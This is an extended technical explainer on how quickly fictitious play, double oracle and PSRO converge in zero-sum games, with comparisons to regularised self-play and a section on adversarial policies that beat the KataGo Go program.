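In a zero-sum game with exact best responses, fictitious play and double oracle both eventually reach an equilibrium, but in the worst case they need more rounds than anyone could run. A 1959 conjecture put a reasonable limit on the number of rounds fictitious play needs in any game, but three papers published between 2014 and 2026 refuted it in stages. Double oracle needs at most one round per strategy, but a game with very short rules can have billions of strategies.

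### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's convergence proof also limits how slowly the duality gap can shrink, as Harold Shapiro worked out in 1958. In a game with m rows and n columns, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times

t^(−1/(m + n − 2))

where the constant depends on the game. If a gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/k), cutting it tenfold takes 10^k times as many rounds. For rock-paper-scissors, m + n − 2 is 4, so the bound allows for 10,000 times as many. With ten strategies per player, it allows for 10^18 times as many.

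In rock-paper-scissors, the gap shrinks much faster than the bound guarantees. Between rounds 136 and 14,851 of the earlier example, a 109-fold increase, the gap shrinks 11-fold, which is close to a rate of t^(−1/2). In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) point out in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that he had some grounds for optimism. Several related algorithms achieve the rate, and in a continuous version of fictitious play, where players adjust all the time instead of in rounds, the gap falls as 1/t.

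Daskalakis and Pan nevertheless found a counterexample to Karlin's conjecture. Each player picks a number from 1 to n, and the row player takes one point from the column player if the numbers match. In this game, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). This happens when an adversary breaks every tie in the way that keeps the gap large, and ties are common because many numbers often have the same score. Daskalakis and Pan therefore left open a weaker conjecture, in which players break ties at random or by a fixed rule. Their simulations suggested that Karlin's rate would hold with random tie-breaking.

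*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted the weaker conjecture with a game that has ten strategies per player and no ties after the first round. One strategy is only an opening move. The other nine form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players spend a long time in one copy before moving to the next. Playing in one copy changes the scores in the other two, so when the players return to a copy, it behaves as if it had partly restarted. The gap falls as t^(−1/3).

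The table shows about how many rounds fictitious play needs in the two games, calculated from the formulas for their scores. An ordinary win is worth one point in both games.

| Duality gap | Rock-paper-scissors | Wang's game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 million | 54 million |
| 0.0001 | 270 million | 50 billion |

At a gap of 0.01, Wang's game takes about four times as long, which a developer might not notice. The difference becomes serious only when the developer needs high precision.

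### Slower than any fixed rate

Abernethy and colleagues then showed that the gap can fall even more slowly than in Wang's game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap falls as t^(−1/k), so no single power of t gives a guaranteed rate for all games. The game has 11 strategies per player for k = 3 and 76 for k = 8. As in Wang's game, there are no ties after a prescribed first move. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

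The construction puts a game inside a larger game. For k = 3, the inner game is rock-paper-scissors. The players go through it in stages, each made up of a run of rock, a run of paper and a run of scissors. Every stage raises the highest score by the same amount but lasts longer than the one before. After q stages, the highest score is proportional to q, and the number of rounds, t, is proportional to q². The gap is twice the highest score divided by t, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/q, or t^(−1/2).

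To slow this down, the larger game keeps sending the players back to earlier stages, where the score rises faster per round:

1. In the qth long stretch, the players go through stages q to 2q − 1 of the inner game.
2. An extra strategy has a score that stays just below the leader's until the stretch ends. It then takes the lead, and both players choose it once.
3. This brings a group of reset strategies into play. The first half of them lower the scores of the inner strategies, which stops those strategies from interrupting the reset.
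4. The other half raise the inner scores again, until the differences between them are the same as at the start of stage q + 1. All the inner scores are now higher than they were at that stage, but by an equal amount.

A best response depends only on which score is highest, so adding the same amount to every inner score doesn't change it. The players continue from stage q + 1 as if they had never gone further, while the highest score keeps its gains. Each stretch takes rounds proportional to q² and adds an amount proportional to q to the highest score. After q stretches, that score is proportional to q² and the number of rounds to q³, so the gap is proportional to t^(−1/3). Using this new game as the inner game of an even larger one gives t^(−1/4), and so on.

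These games settle the mathematical question but are a poor guide to delays in practice. With all payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap in the 11-strategy game eventually follows 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ × t^(−1/3), so it is already too small to matter by the time it starts shrinking at this slow rate. The constant is so small largely because of one enormous payoff for the opening move, but even relative to the other payoffs it is only about 10⁻⁵. In the game for k = 4, the first long stretch alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Abernethy and colleagues chose their payoffs to make the proof work and do not claim that such extreme numbers are necessary. Wang's game has ordinary payoffs, so it is a better guide to how many rounds a slow game might need.

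### Where fictitious play is faster

Mathematicians have proved Karlin's rate for two classes of games. In 2021, Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Wibisono proved it for games like the number-matching one, where the row player earns something only for a match, but the amount can depend on the number. Their proof requires each player to break ties by a fixed order of preference. For weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of moves, the rate follows from the bound by Lazarsfeld and colleagues described earlier. Nobody has yet found a general test for whether play converges quickly in a given game.

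A developer can also change the algorithm so that it adds a random amount to every strategy's score before picking the highest. In *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, Dziwoki and Horčík (2026) prove that this version is fast in every zero-sum game. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has 1,000 strategies, a run of 3,300 rounds has at least a 50% chance of reaching a gap of 0.1. With a million strategies, 5,300 rounds are enough. Cutting the gap tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds, whatever the game. But the algorithm has to change the score of every strategy individually, which is impossible when the strategies are neural networks.

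Markakis and Santorinaios give the latest best response the weight that makes the gap smallest, instead of the usual 1/t. Always using this weight can leave the algorithm stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best weight for paper is 2/3. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses, and if both players choose paper again, any further weight on it makes the gap larger. The algorithm should stop there permanently, but in their test, rounding errors got it moving again. They therefore set a minimum weight and prove that the gap then falls as 1/t, multiplied by a constant that depends on the game.

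### Double oracle and the bigger-number game

Double oracle avoids this slow averaging, but it still has to find the right strategies. Zhang and Sandholm use what they call the bigger-number game to show how long that search can take.

Both players choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1. If the numbers are equal, nobody scores. Otherwise, the player with the bigger number wins one point, or two points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1, the highest number. Suppose both start with 0:

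| Round | Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| n | 0 to n − 1 | n − 1 | n − 1 | 0 |

Because of the two-point bonus, the best response is to pick the number one above the opponent's, so double oracle climbs one number at a time. Exploitability stays at 2, its highest possible value, until the last round, so stopping early does not lower it, even though each new strategy beats all the earlier ones.

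This matters because n can be very large compared with the size of the rules. Players can write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing the opponent's digits, and a machine can compare the two numbers as they come in using only a few states per digit. With k digits there are 2^k numbers, so twenty digits give about a million. Even if both players start from random numbers, double oracle then needs at least 350,000 rounds on average.

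The game has no cycles, because the bigger number always wins. Naive self-play with exact best responses would move up through the numbers in about as many rounds, without storing any old strategies. Progress is slow because each best response is only a small step up, and keeping past opponents doesn't make the steps larger.

### Which results depend on bad luck?

Zhang and Sandholm prove five lower bounds, all of which grow exponentially with k. For some of these, they assume that whenever the algorithm has several equally good options, it takes the one that delays it most.

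| Game | Strategies in the smallest equilibrium | Choices that must be the worst possible |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a string of k digits | 2^k | none |
| Bigger number, with the bonus | 1 | none (the start is random) |
| Bigger number, without the bonus | 1 | best responses |
| A number game that is not zero-sum | 1 | starting strategies and equilibria |
| Matching pennies in one of k positions | 2 | starting strategies, equilibria and best responses |

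Only the first two results hold regardless of how the algorithm breaks ties. In the first game, one player picks a binary string and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium mixes every possible string, so double oracle has to add them all. It reaches a good approximation much sooner, and after 200 rounds neither player can gain more than about 0.01 by changing strategy. The bigger-number game with the bonus is therefore the most troubling of the five. Its equilibrium is as simple as possible and its best responses are unique, yet the players are still fully exploitable after a long run.

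Without the bonus, any bigger number is an equally good response, so double oracle is slow only if it always picks the smallest one. Dziwoki and Horčík show that picking at random is enough to avoid this. Each improvement then halves the distance to the top on average, and a game with a million numbers takes an average of at most about 57 rounds. With the bonus, larger random changes to the scores also reduce the average number of rounds to the order of log n. On random games, however, these changes did not speed up double oracle, and large ones sometimes slowed it down.

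No choice of opponent mixture can remove the problem completely. Dziwoki and Horčík cite a 2016 theorem by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren about algorithms that learn about the game only through best responses. For some games with n strategies, any such algorithm needs about √n rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Every zero-sum game has an approximate equilibrium that mixes only about log n strategies, but these algorithms may take a very long time to find it.

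### Why practice is kinder

Even in games too large to list, the tens or hundreds of rounds mentioned earlier are usually enough, partly because many games have equilibria that use few strategies. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found this in tens of games taken from real applications. It also proves that if a game has a single equilibrium, the number of strategies in either player's mixture is at most the number available to the player with fewer options. In the earlier example with 92 possible camera placements, the robot therefore needs at most 92 paths if the equilibrium is unique, however many the map allows.

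Double oracle needs many rounds when the equilibrium uses many strategies, because it has to add at least that many to its pools. In random symmetric games, the equilibrium uses about half of all strategies on average. A run can also be long when the equilibrium is small, as the bigger-number game shows.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a method that explores more widely before selecting which strategies to add. The aim is to make the number of rounds depend on S, the number of strategies in the equilibrium. In games constructed to test this idea, the expected number of rounds is at most 2 + 2S with enough exploration. According to the paper, useful limits for general games are hard to obtain.

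The practical evidence is also limited, because nobody can calculate exact exploitability in a very large game. "Enough rounds" therefore usually means enough to play well against the opponents available for testing. A run of the bigger-number game that stopped halfway would look just as successful by that standard, since its newest strategy beats every earlier one in the pool.

### What a round costs

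In PSRO, every round requires a full reinforcement learning run for each player. If each run takes a day and the two players train in parallel, 30 rounds take a month. The 350,000 rounds of the bigger-number game would take more than 950 years. Pipeline PSRO shortens the total time by starting to train later policies before earlier ones finish, but each policy still needs its own training.

The number of evaluation games grows too. After 100 rounds, the table of results has about 10,000 entries. If each entry takes 3,000 games, filling the table takes 30 million games.

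Neural fictitious self-play keeps updating the same networks instead of training a new one from scratch. Each update takes little compute but moves the policy only part of the way to a best response, so comparing its number of updates with PSRO's number of rounds would be misleading.

Even between versions of double oracle, fewer rounds do not always mean less work. Extensive-form double oracle, a version for games like poker, builds its restricted game from individual actions instead of complete strategies. Thirty yes-or-no decisions give 2³⁰ complete strategies, about a billion, but only 60 actions, so the algorithm can add at most 60 actions before it has the whole game. But *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the total work can still grow exponentially with the number of restricted games. Each time the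 game expands, the algorithm halves the error it will accept, which takes four times as many steps. Ten halvings multiply the work by about a million. Tang and colleagues removed the exponential growth by changing how often the algorithm looks for new best responses.

Sharing training data between players also reduces the number of games needed. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, both players learn their next policies from one set of recorded games between the current mixtures. These games may contain few of the positions that a better policy would reach, a weakness shared by the stored poker games discussed earlier. Adding some exploratory moves to the recorded play helped considerably. In Leduc poker, this version came close to ordinary PSRO's accuracy with far fewer training games.

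### When the best response is only approximate

All the guarantees for double oracle so far assume that the algorithm finds an exact best response. If it instead always finds a response within ε of the best one, then when it can no longer find an improvement, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, so the result is an approximate equilibrium. Errors in the table of results can increase this possible gain by up to 2δ if every entry is within δ of its true value.

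A neural network has no such ε. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that reinforcement learning may fail to find a good response, especially in complex tasks. Dinh and colleagues accordingly list PSRO's total running time as unknown.

PSRO can also stop too early because training fails to find a better strategy. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool contains only rock and paper, so its equilibrium is to always play paper. If training does not discover scissors, PSRO finds no improvement and stops. A developer who measures exploitability with the same training method will get 0, although the true value is 1. In large games, measured exploitability is therefore only a lower bound, and a stronger or differently trained opponent may reveal more.

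Occasionally the rules of a game can confirm that a learned response is a true best response. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses deep reinforcement learning to find one player's responses and an exact search through a fixed list of policies to find the attacker's. It calls the usual result an "empirical equilibrium" because the learned responses have no known error limit. But the number of captures cannot fall below zero, so a learned response that holds the attacker to zero captures must be a true best response. If the final strategies allow no captures and the table of results is accurate, they form a true equilibrium.

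## Do they beat well-tuned ordinary self-play?

In the most careful comparisons so far, neural fictitious self-play and PSRO have usually lost to well-tuned self-play. The winning versions of self-play reward the learner for staying a little random and limit how much it changes in each update, which can stop cycling without storing past opponents. The evidence comes mostly from card, dice and board games, and nobody has run an equally careful test in a game as large as StarCraft.

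### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods. Three are general-purpose policy gradient methods, trained by ordinary self-play: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Researchers designed the other four specifically for games with hidden information:

- neural fictitious self-play
- PSRO
- ESCHER, a neural network version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which is a standard method for solving poker and shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better in the past
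- R-NaD, which DeepMind used for the board game Stratego and which changes the rewards so that learning settles down.

One of the five test games is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex played on 3×3 boards, with each player's moves hidden from the other. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again in the normal versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones.

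These games have between 6 and 27 million situations in which a player may have to choose an action, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. A computer can still find the exact best response to a trained network in under two minutes, so the study did not have to estimate exploitability with another learner.

Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, 350 in all, and trained each combination three times on every game. They then retrained the five best combinations for each method and game ten times with new random seeds, so that the result would not depend on a lucky first run. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took over 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 per run.

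None of the four specialised methods outperformed the policy gradient methods. ESCHER was far behind in every game. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched or came close to the policy gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did badly in both tic-tac-toe games and in abrupt Hex. The table shows PSRO's exploitability during the search for good settings, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

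| Game | Best tenth of PSRO settings, at most | Median PSRO setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, normal | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Hex, abrupt | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe, normal | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.80 | 0.99 |

For comparison, MMD reached about 0.14 in normal tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Hex when Rudolph and colleagues checked their implementation. They estimated both figures with a trained opponent, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

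In normal Hex, PSRO found an exact equilibrium in some runs. The first player has a strategy that always wins without any randomness, so PSRO doesn't need to find a good mixture of strategies. In the other three games in the table, the average result under best play is a fraction of a win. Since these games involve no dice or cards, at least one player has to randomise.

The policies also played each other. The policy gradient methods beat or tied all the others and were about equally strong among themselves. Neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and ESCHER were not competitive.

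PSRO's already poor results got worse when Rudolph and colleagues trained each best response for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000. A likely reason is that longer training left time for fewer rounds. If a game lasts ten steps, 160,000 games use 1.6 million steps, so the whole budget covers about three best responses per player.

Progress can be slow even without neural networks. After 512 rounds in the three games that require randomness, fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability between 0.10 and 0.29, while the best versions of CFR were below 0.001.

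### How self-play can settle down without a record

Rudolph and colleagues expected this result because MMD had already done well in earlier work, and PPO has similar ingredients. At each update, MMD chooses the strategy that maximises

expected score − α × (distance from a reference strategy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current strategy)

Both distances are KL divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The reference strategy usually gives every action the same probability, so the first penalty acts as a bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus. The second penalty limits the size of each update, and a smaller η makes updates smaller. Adding such penalties is called regularisation. PPO can also include an entropy bonus, and it limits update size by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage in one update.

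Rock-paper-scissors shows why it helps to have both. Suppose a learner trains against itself and is already close to the even mixture. Each MMD update then multiplies its distance from that mixture by about

√(1 + η²/3) / (1 + αη)

The numerator comes from chasing the current opponent, which pushes the learner outwards, as in the disc game, and the denominator comes from the bonus, which pulls the learner back.

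| Bonus α | Step size η | Distance after each update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | grows by 0.17% |
| 0.05 | no limit | grows about 11.5-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | shrinks by 0.33% |

Small steps alone slow the spiral but don't stop it. With the bonus alone, the learner overshoots and goes back to cycling between nearly pure strategies. With both, its distance from equilibrium halves about every 210 updates, and the latest version is safe to deploy.

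In rock-paper-scissors, the bonus does no harm because the equilibrium already plays all three moves equally often, but in most games it pulls the learner away from the best strategy. With α = 0.05, a learner choosing between two actions whose values differ by 0.05 points picks the worse one about 27% of the time.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce this bias in *NashPG* by replacing the reference strategy with the learner's current strategy at regular intervals. They prove that an exact version of the procedure gets closer at every stage until it reaches equilibrium. The version for neural networks has no such guarantee.

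Regularisation methods can also use a little information from past versions of the agent. NashPG keeps one old strategy as its reference, and *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses a version of PPO that stays close to a moving average of its past weights. Neither method requires games against old versions.

### Why self-play used to look weaker

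PPO was often a weak baseline in earlier papers, and Rudolph and colleagues think poor tuning may be the reason. In their runs, the policy gradient methods did best on average with an entropy bonus between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01, which suits tasks without an opponent, where an agent usually has little reason to stay unpredictable.

Researchers who believed that ordinary self-play could not work in these games also had little reason to look for better settings. In large games, many of them judged agents by playing them against each other, which makes tuning harder because a setting can win by exploiting one opponent's weakness. Exact exploitability was usually available only for very small games such as Leduc poker. A learner in such a game meets the same few situations repeatedly and needs very precise probabilities, while a learner in a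 large game has to play well in situations it has never seen.

Tuning can also favour self-play. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, tuned the learning rates of its policy gradient methods but ran neural fictitious self-play with recommended settings. Another auction study, *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), reports that after 300,000 games PPG had reached an exploitability of 0.0007, while neural fictitious self-play had only fallen from 1.83 to 1.16. The study scored the policy gradient methods on an average of their strategies from late in training, so it doesn't show that their latest versions were equally hard to exploit.

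Rudolph and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning attempts, but they varied most settings by at most a factor of eight. They acknowledge that better settings for the specialised methods may lie outside that range. They also tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, including several designed to speed up PSRO.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

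The methods in the original study also used different learning algorithms. Neural fictitious self-play and PSRO found their best responses with deep Q-learning, while the self-play methods used policy gradients. Some of the gap could therefore have come from the learning algorithm rather than the choice of opponents.

Yu and colleagues removed this difference by using PPO to train the best responses. They also gave the methods the same network architectures and matched their training budgets where possible. In seven games, neural fictitious self-play and PSRO still often learned more slowly than NashPG. The table shows NashPG's average payoff against three other methods in the largest games. A positive number means NashPG won.

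| Opponent | Liar's Dice | Hold'em poker | Battleship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | +0.01 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| PSRO | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

MMD, which is regularised self-play with a fixed reference, roughly tied with NashPG in two of the three games. The methods that use past opponents lost in all three. But PSRO ran for only 25 rounds, and a game that needs hundreds of strategies might require many more.

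The learning algorithm did matter for R-NaD. When Yu and colleagues replaced its update rule with PPO, it improved substantially in the larger games and nearly caught up with NashPG.

In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) tuned PPO and similar self-play methods to beat the figures from Rudolph and colleagues in three games. They then lowered exploitability by more than a further 15% by reducing noise in the learning signal. They did not test any method that trains against past opponents. Farina also worked on the original study, so the results from Yu and colleagues are better independent evidence.

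In some tests, neither approach produced an agent that was safe from exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in which new PPO opponents were trained to exploit frozen agents. Depending on the side they attacked, these opponents succeeded 96% or 91% of the time against agents from ordinary PPO self-play, and 97% or 88% of the time against PSRO agents.

The training budget might also change the ranking. Preliminary experiments by Rudolph and colleagues suggested that all seven methods would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. A method that starts slowly could catch up, and a self-play learner could start cycling later in training.

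Self-play can keep working in much longer runs. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent only against its current version in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Training took seven days on four GPUs. The project's page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, lists 260 billion timesteps, 26,000 times as many as in each run of the original study. The agent topped all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

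The agent's deployed weights are a moving average over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early part of training, this average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games against it. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains behaviour against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. They didn't test whether adding past opponents would improve the agent.

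In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) also used self-play to reach a vastly superhuman level for a few thousand dollars, with the help of search during play. Training against past opponents is therefore not necessary for superhuman play in some very large games. However, beating people does not show how exploitable an agent is, and these results don't show whether a pool of past opponents would have reduced that risk.

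The best evidence for using past opponents comes from StarCraft, where adding them to AlphaStar's self-play greatly reduced forgetting. The penalty for straying from human play, a form of regularisation, had not prevented the forgetting by itself. But nobody tuned that penalty to stop cycling, and the tests don't show what a well-chosen entropy bonus would have achieved.

Some developers still find a wider range of opponents useful. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained simulated badminton players mostly against recent checkpoints, and progress leveled off after about 3 million steps. Ding suspected overfitting to the newest opponents and switched to drawing 70% of opponents from a broader set of historical checkpoints.

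### Current and past opponents in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared training opponents while keeping the learning algorithm the same. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which players race to get rid of their cards. One PPO agent trained against its current version, another against a mix that included up to 20 saved checkpoints, and a third only against "Smart", a program with hand-written rules. Each trained for 320,000 games. The table shows how often each agent won against three copies of a test program, where an average player would win 25% of games.

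| Test opponents | Trained against current version | Trained against checkpoints | Trained against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Greedy | 64.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% |
| Smart | 43.5% | 40.6% | 37.8% |

Current-version self-play did best against all three, even against the program that the third agent had trained to beat. Patwa suggests that checkpoints dilute the learning signal because the agent spends part of its training on old versions' mistakes, which it can already exploit, while playing the current version exposes weaknesses it still has. Patwa adds that the extra variety might improve robustness in longer training.

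The differences between the first two agents are small. Each win rate comes from 1,000 games, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of two or three points, and each result comes from one training run. A second learning algorithm produced the same ordering, with gaps of 3.7 to 6.1 points.

The amount of training data also differed. In current-version self-play, the agent learned from all four seats, but against checkpoints it learned only from the seats it controlled. This difference could explain some or all of the gap, even if the signal wasn't diluted.

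The entropy bonus made a larger difference than the choice between current and past opponents. The PPO agent's win rate against Smart rose from 37.1% to 43.5% when the bonus was raised from 0 to 0.05, but fell to 39.7% at 0.10. Big 2 has four players, though, so these results are weak evidence about exploitability in two-player games.

### What a record of opponents costs

Even if past opponents improve an agent, a developer has to weigh the benefit against several practical costs:

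- Some games go to opponents that are too weak or, as Gavin and Bronz add, too strong to teach the learner much. Prioritised sampling reduces this waste but needs up-to-date win rates.
- Storage grows with the number of checkpoints. The Generals.io network has about 15 million parameters, or roughly 60 megabytes at standard precision, so even 900 copies would fit in 55 gigabytes. Storage becomes a much bigger problem with large language models. Neural fictitious self-play avoids saving every model but needs a large buffer of old moves, which Rudolph and colleagues capped at 4 million examples because of memory limits.
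- Running many models at once is less efficient than running one. In ordinary self-play, a GPU can process both players' decisions in a single batch. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing agent that drew its opponents from about 55 of its own snapshots and 20 other fixed policies, each with its own weights.
- PSRO's table of results grows with the square of the pool. With the default settings that Rudolph and colleagues started from, each best response trains for 1,000 games and each table entry takes another 1,000. When both players' pools grow from nine policies to ten, training takes 2,000 games and filling the 19 new entries takes 19,000.
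- Deploying the final mixture means either keeping all its policies available or paying to train one more network that imitates them.

Regularised self-play avoids most of these drawbacks. NashPG stores only the current and reference policies, and its code differs from ordinary PPO by about 20 lines. The developer still has to choose how strongly to regularise. In two small poker games, Yu and colleagues found that too little regularisation let noise disrupt learning, while too much slowed learning or left the final strategy further from equilibrium.

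## Does an agent trained on past attackers withstand a new one?

An agent trained on past attackers usually does not withstand a new one that trains specifically to beat it. In the best-documented case, a superhuman Go program learned to beat every attacker it had trained against but still lost most of its games to the next one. Training against past opponents protects an agent from strategies similar to theirs, but a new attacker can search for a different strategy.

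### A move that nobody has played

Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, while paper covers it and wins. The table shows the score of each move on the left against each move along the top.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
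| Well | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose a training run has produced equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors but never the well. The even mixture of the three scores an average of 0 against every opponent in the record, so testing it against them reveals no weakness. But the well wins an average of 1/3 of a point per game against the mixture, because it beats two of the three moves and loses to the third.

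The well would be the exact best response to the record, but a neural network can miss such a strategy, as happened with the air attacks in the earlier StarCraft example.

More generally, suppose a defender loses at most L to any recorded attacker, and some mixture of those attackers scores within ε of the new attacker against every defender. Then

loss to the new attacker ≤ L + ε

Training against the record can lower L but not ε, which can fall only if different attackers are added to the record. If ε is large, a low loss against the record guarantees little about how the agent will do against a new attacker.

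*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) proves a related result about learning an equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded games. The recorded games must cover both play between the equilibrium strategies and what happens when either player deviates while the other keeps to the equilibrium.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which was trained by self-play. KataGo searches ahead before each move and plays better with more search steps, called visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

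The attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak checkpoints. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained an attacker against the patched program, it learned to exploit a completely different weakness.

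The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Without the passing rule, KataGo lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Even at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

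The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues found that cycles become rarer as play approaches the best possible, but this cycle connects players of very different skill. Testing a program only against strong players would miss such a cycle.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

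### Nine rounds of attack and defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeated rounds of training would eventually remove KataGo's weakness. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo had used 282 GPU-days and the attacker 5,114, about 18 times as many.

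KataGo learns from a sliding window of recent games, and the window was large enough to keep games from every round. The defender therefore kept training on old attacks, although Tseng and colleagues had not planned this.

With enough search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against them. But the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, beat the final defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

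Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played against the intermediate defenders. At 512 visits, these attackers beat the final defender in 81% and 91% of games. Their win rates fell to 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make some attacks harder.

The table compares how old and new attackers performed against this program and three versions of KataGo from its official training run. The last column gives the computation used to train the new attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the defended program. The tests of old attackers used varying amounts of search.

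| Defended program | Old attacker wins | New attacker wins | Visits in new test | New attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | a few percent | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | a few percent | 81% | 512 | 5% |

These defenders lost because the past attackers they trained against didn't cover the next attack. They still beat the old attackers, so forgetting doesn't explain the losses. Cycling doesn't either, because the later attackers also beat the earlier defenders.

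The new attacks still closely resembled the old ones. All nine attackers, and the two trained separately, won by capturing a ring. They differed mainly in the ring's size and position and the arrangement of stones inside it. A person who understands one version can defend against them all by capturing the stones inside the ring first. KataGo's network did not generalise in this way, so attacks that look alike to a person can still be far apart in the sense relevant to ε.

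A different attack made the December 2023 version give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and a new ring attack to the training data in February 2024. By May, the first attack's win rate had fallen to 0% and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. Turning an older attacker into the one that won 75% then took only 293 more GPU-days of training.

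Changing the network architecture did not help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They consider self-play a likely cause, because playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

The extra defensive training also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play. KataGo's original 2022 network beat the program from the ninth round in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

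Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developer began releasing in May 2024. No attack on these networks seems to have been published since, so it is unclear whether they have the same weakness. Both Go papers suggest PSRO as a defence, but neither tested it. Their results therefore show the limits of training against one line of attackers, in which each round's attacker continues from the last, and not of every method that uses past opponents.

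### Training against many opponents at once

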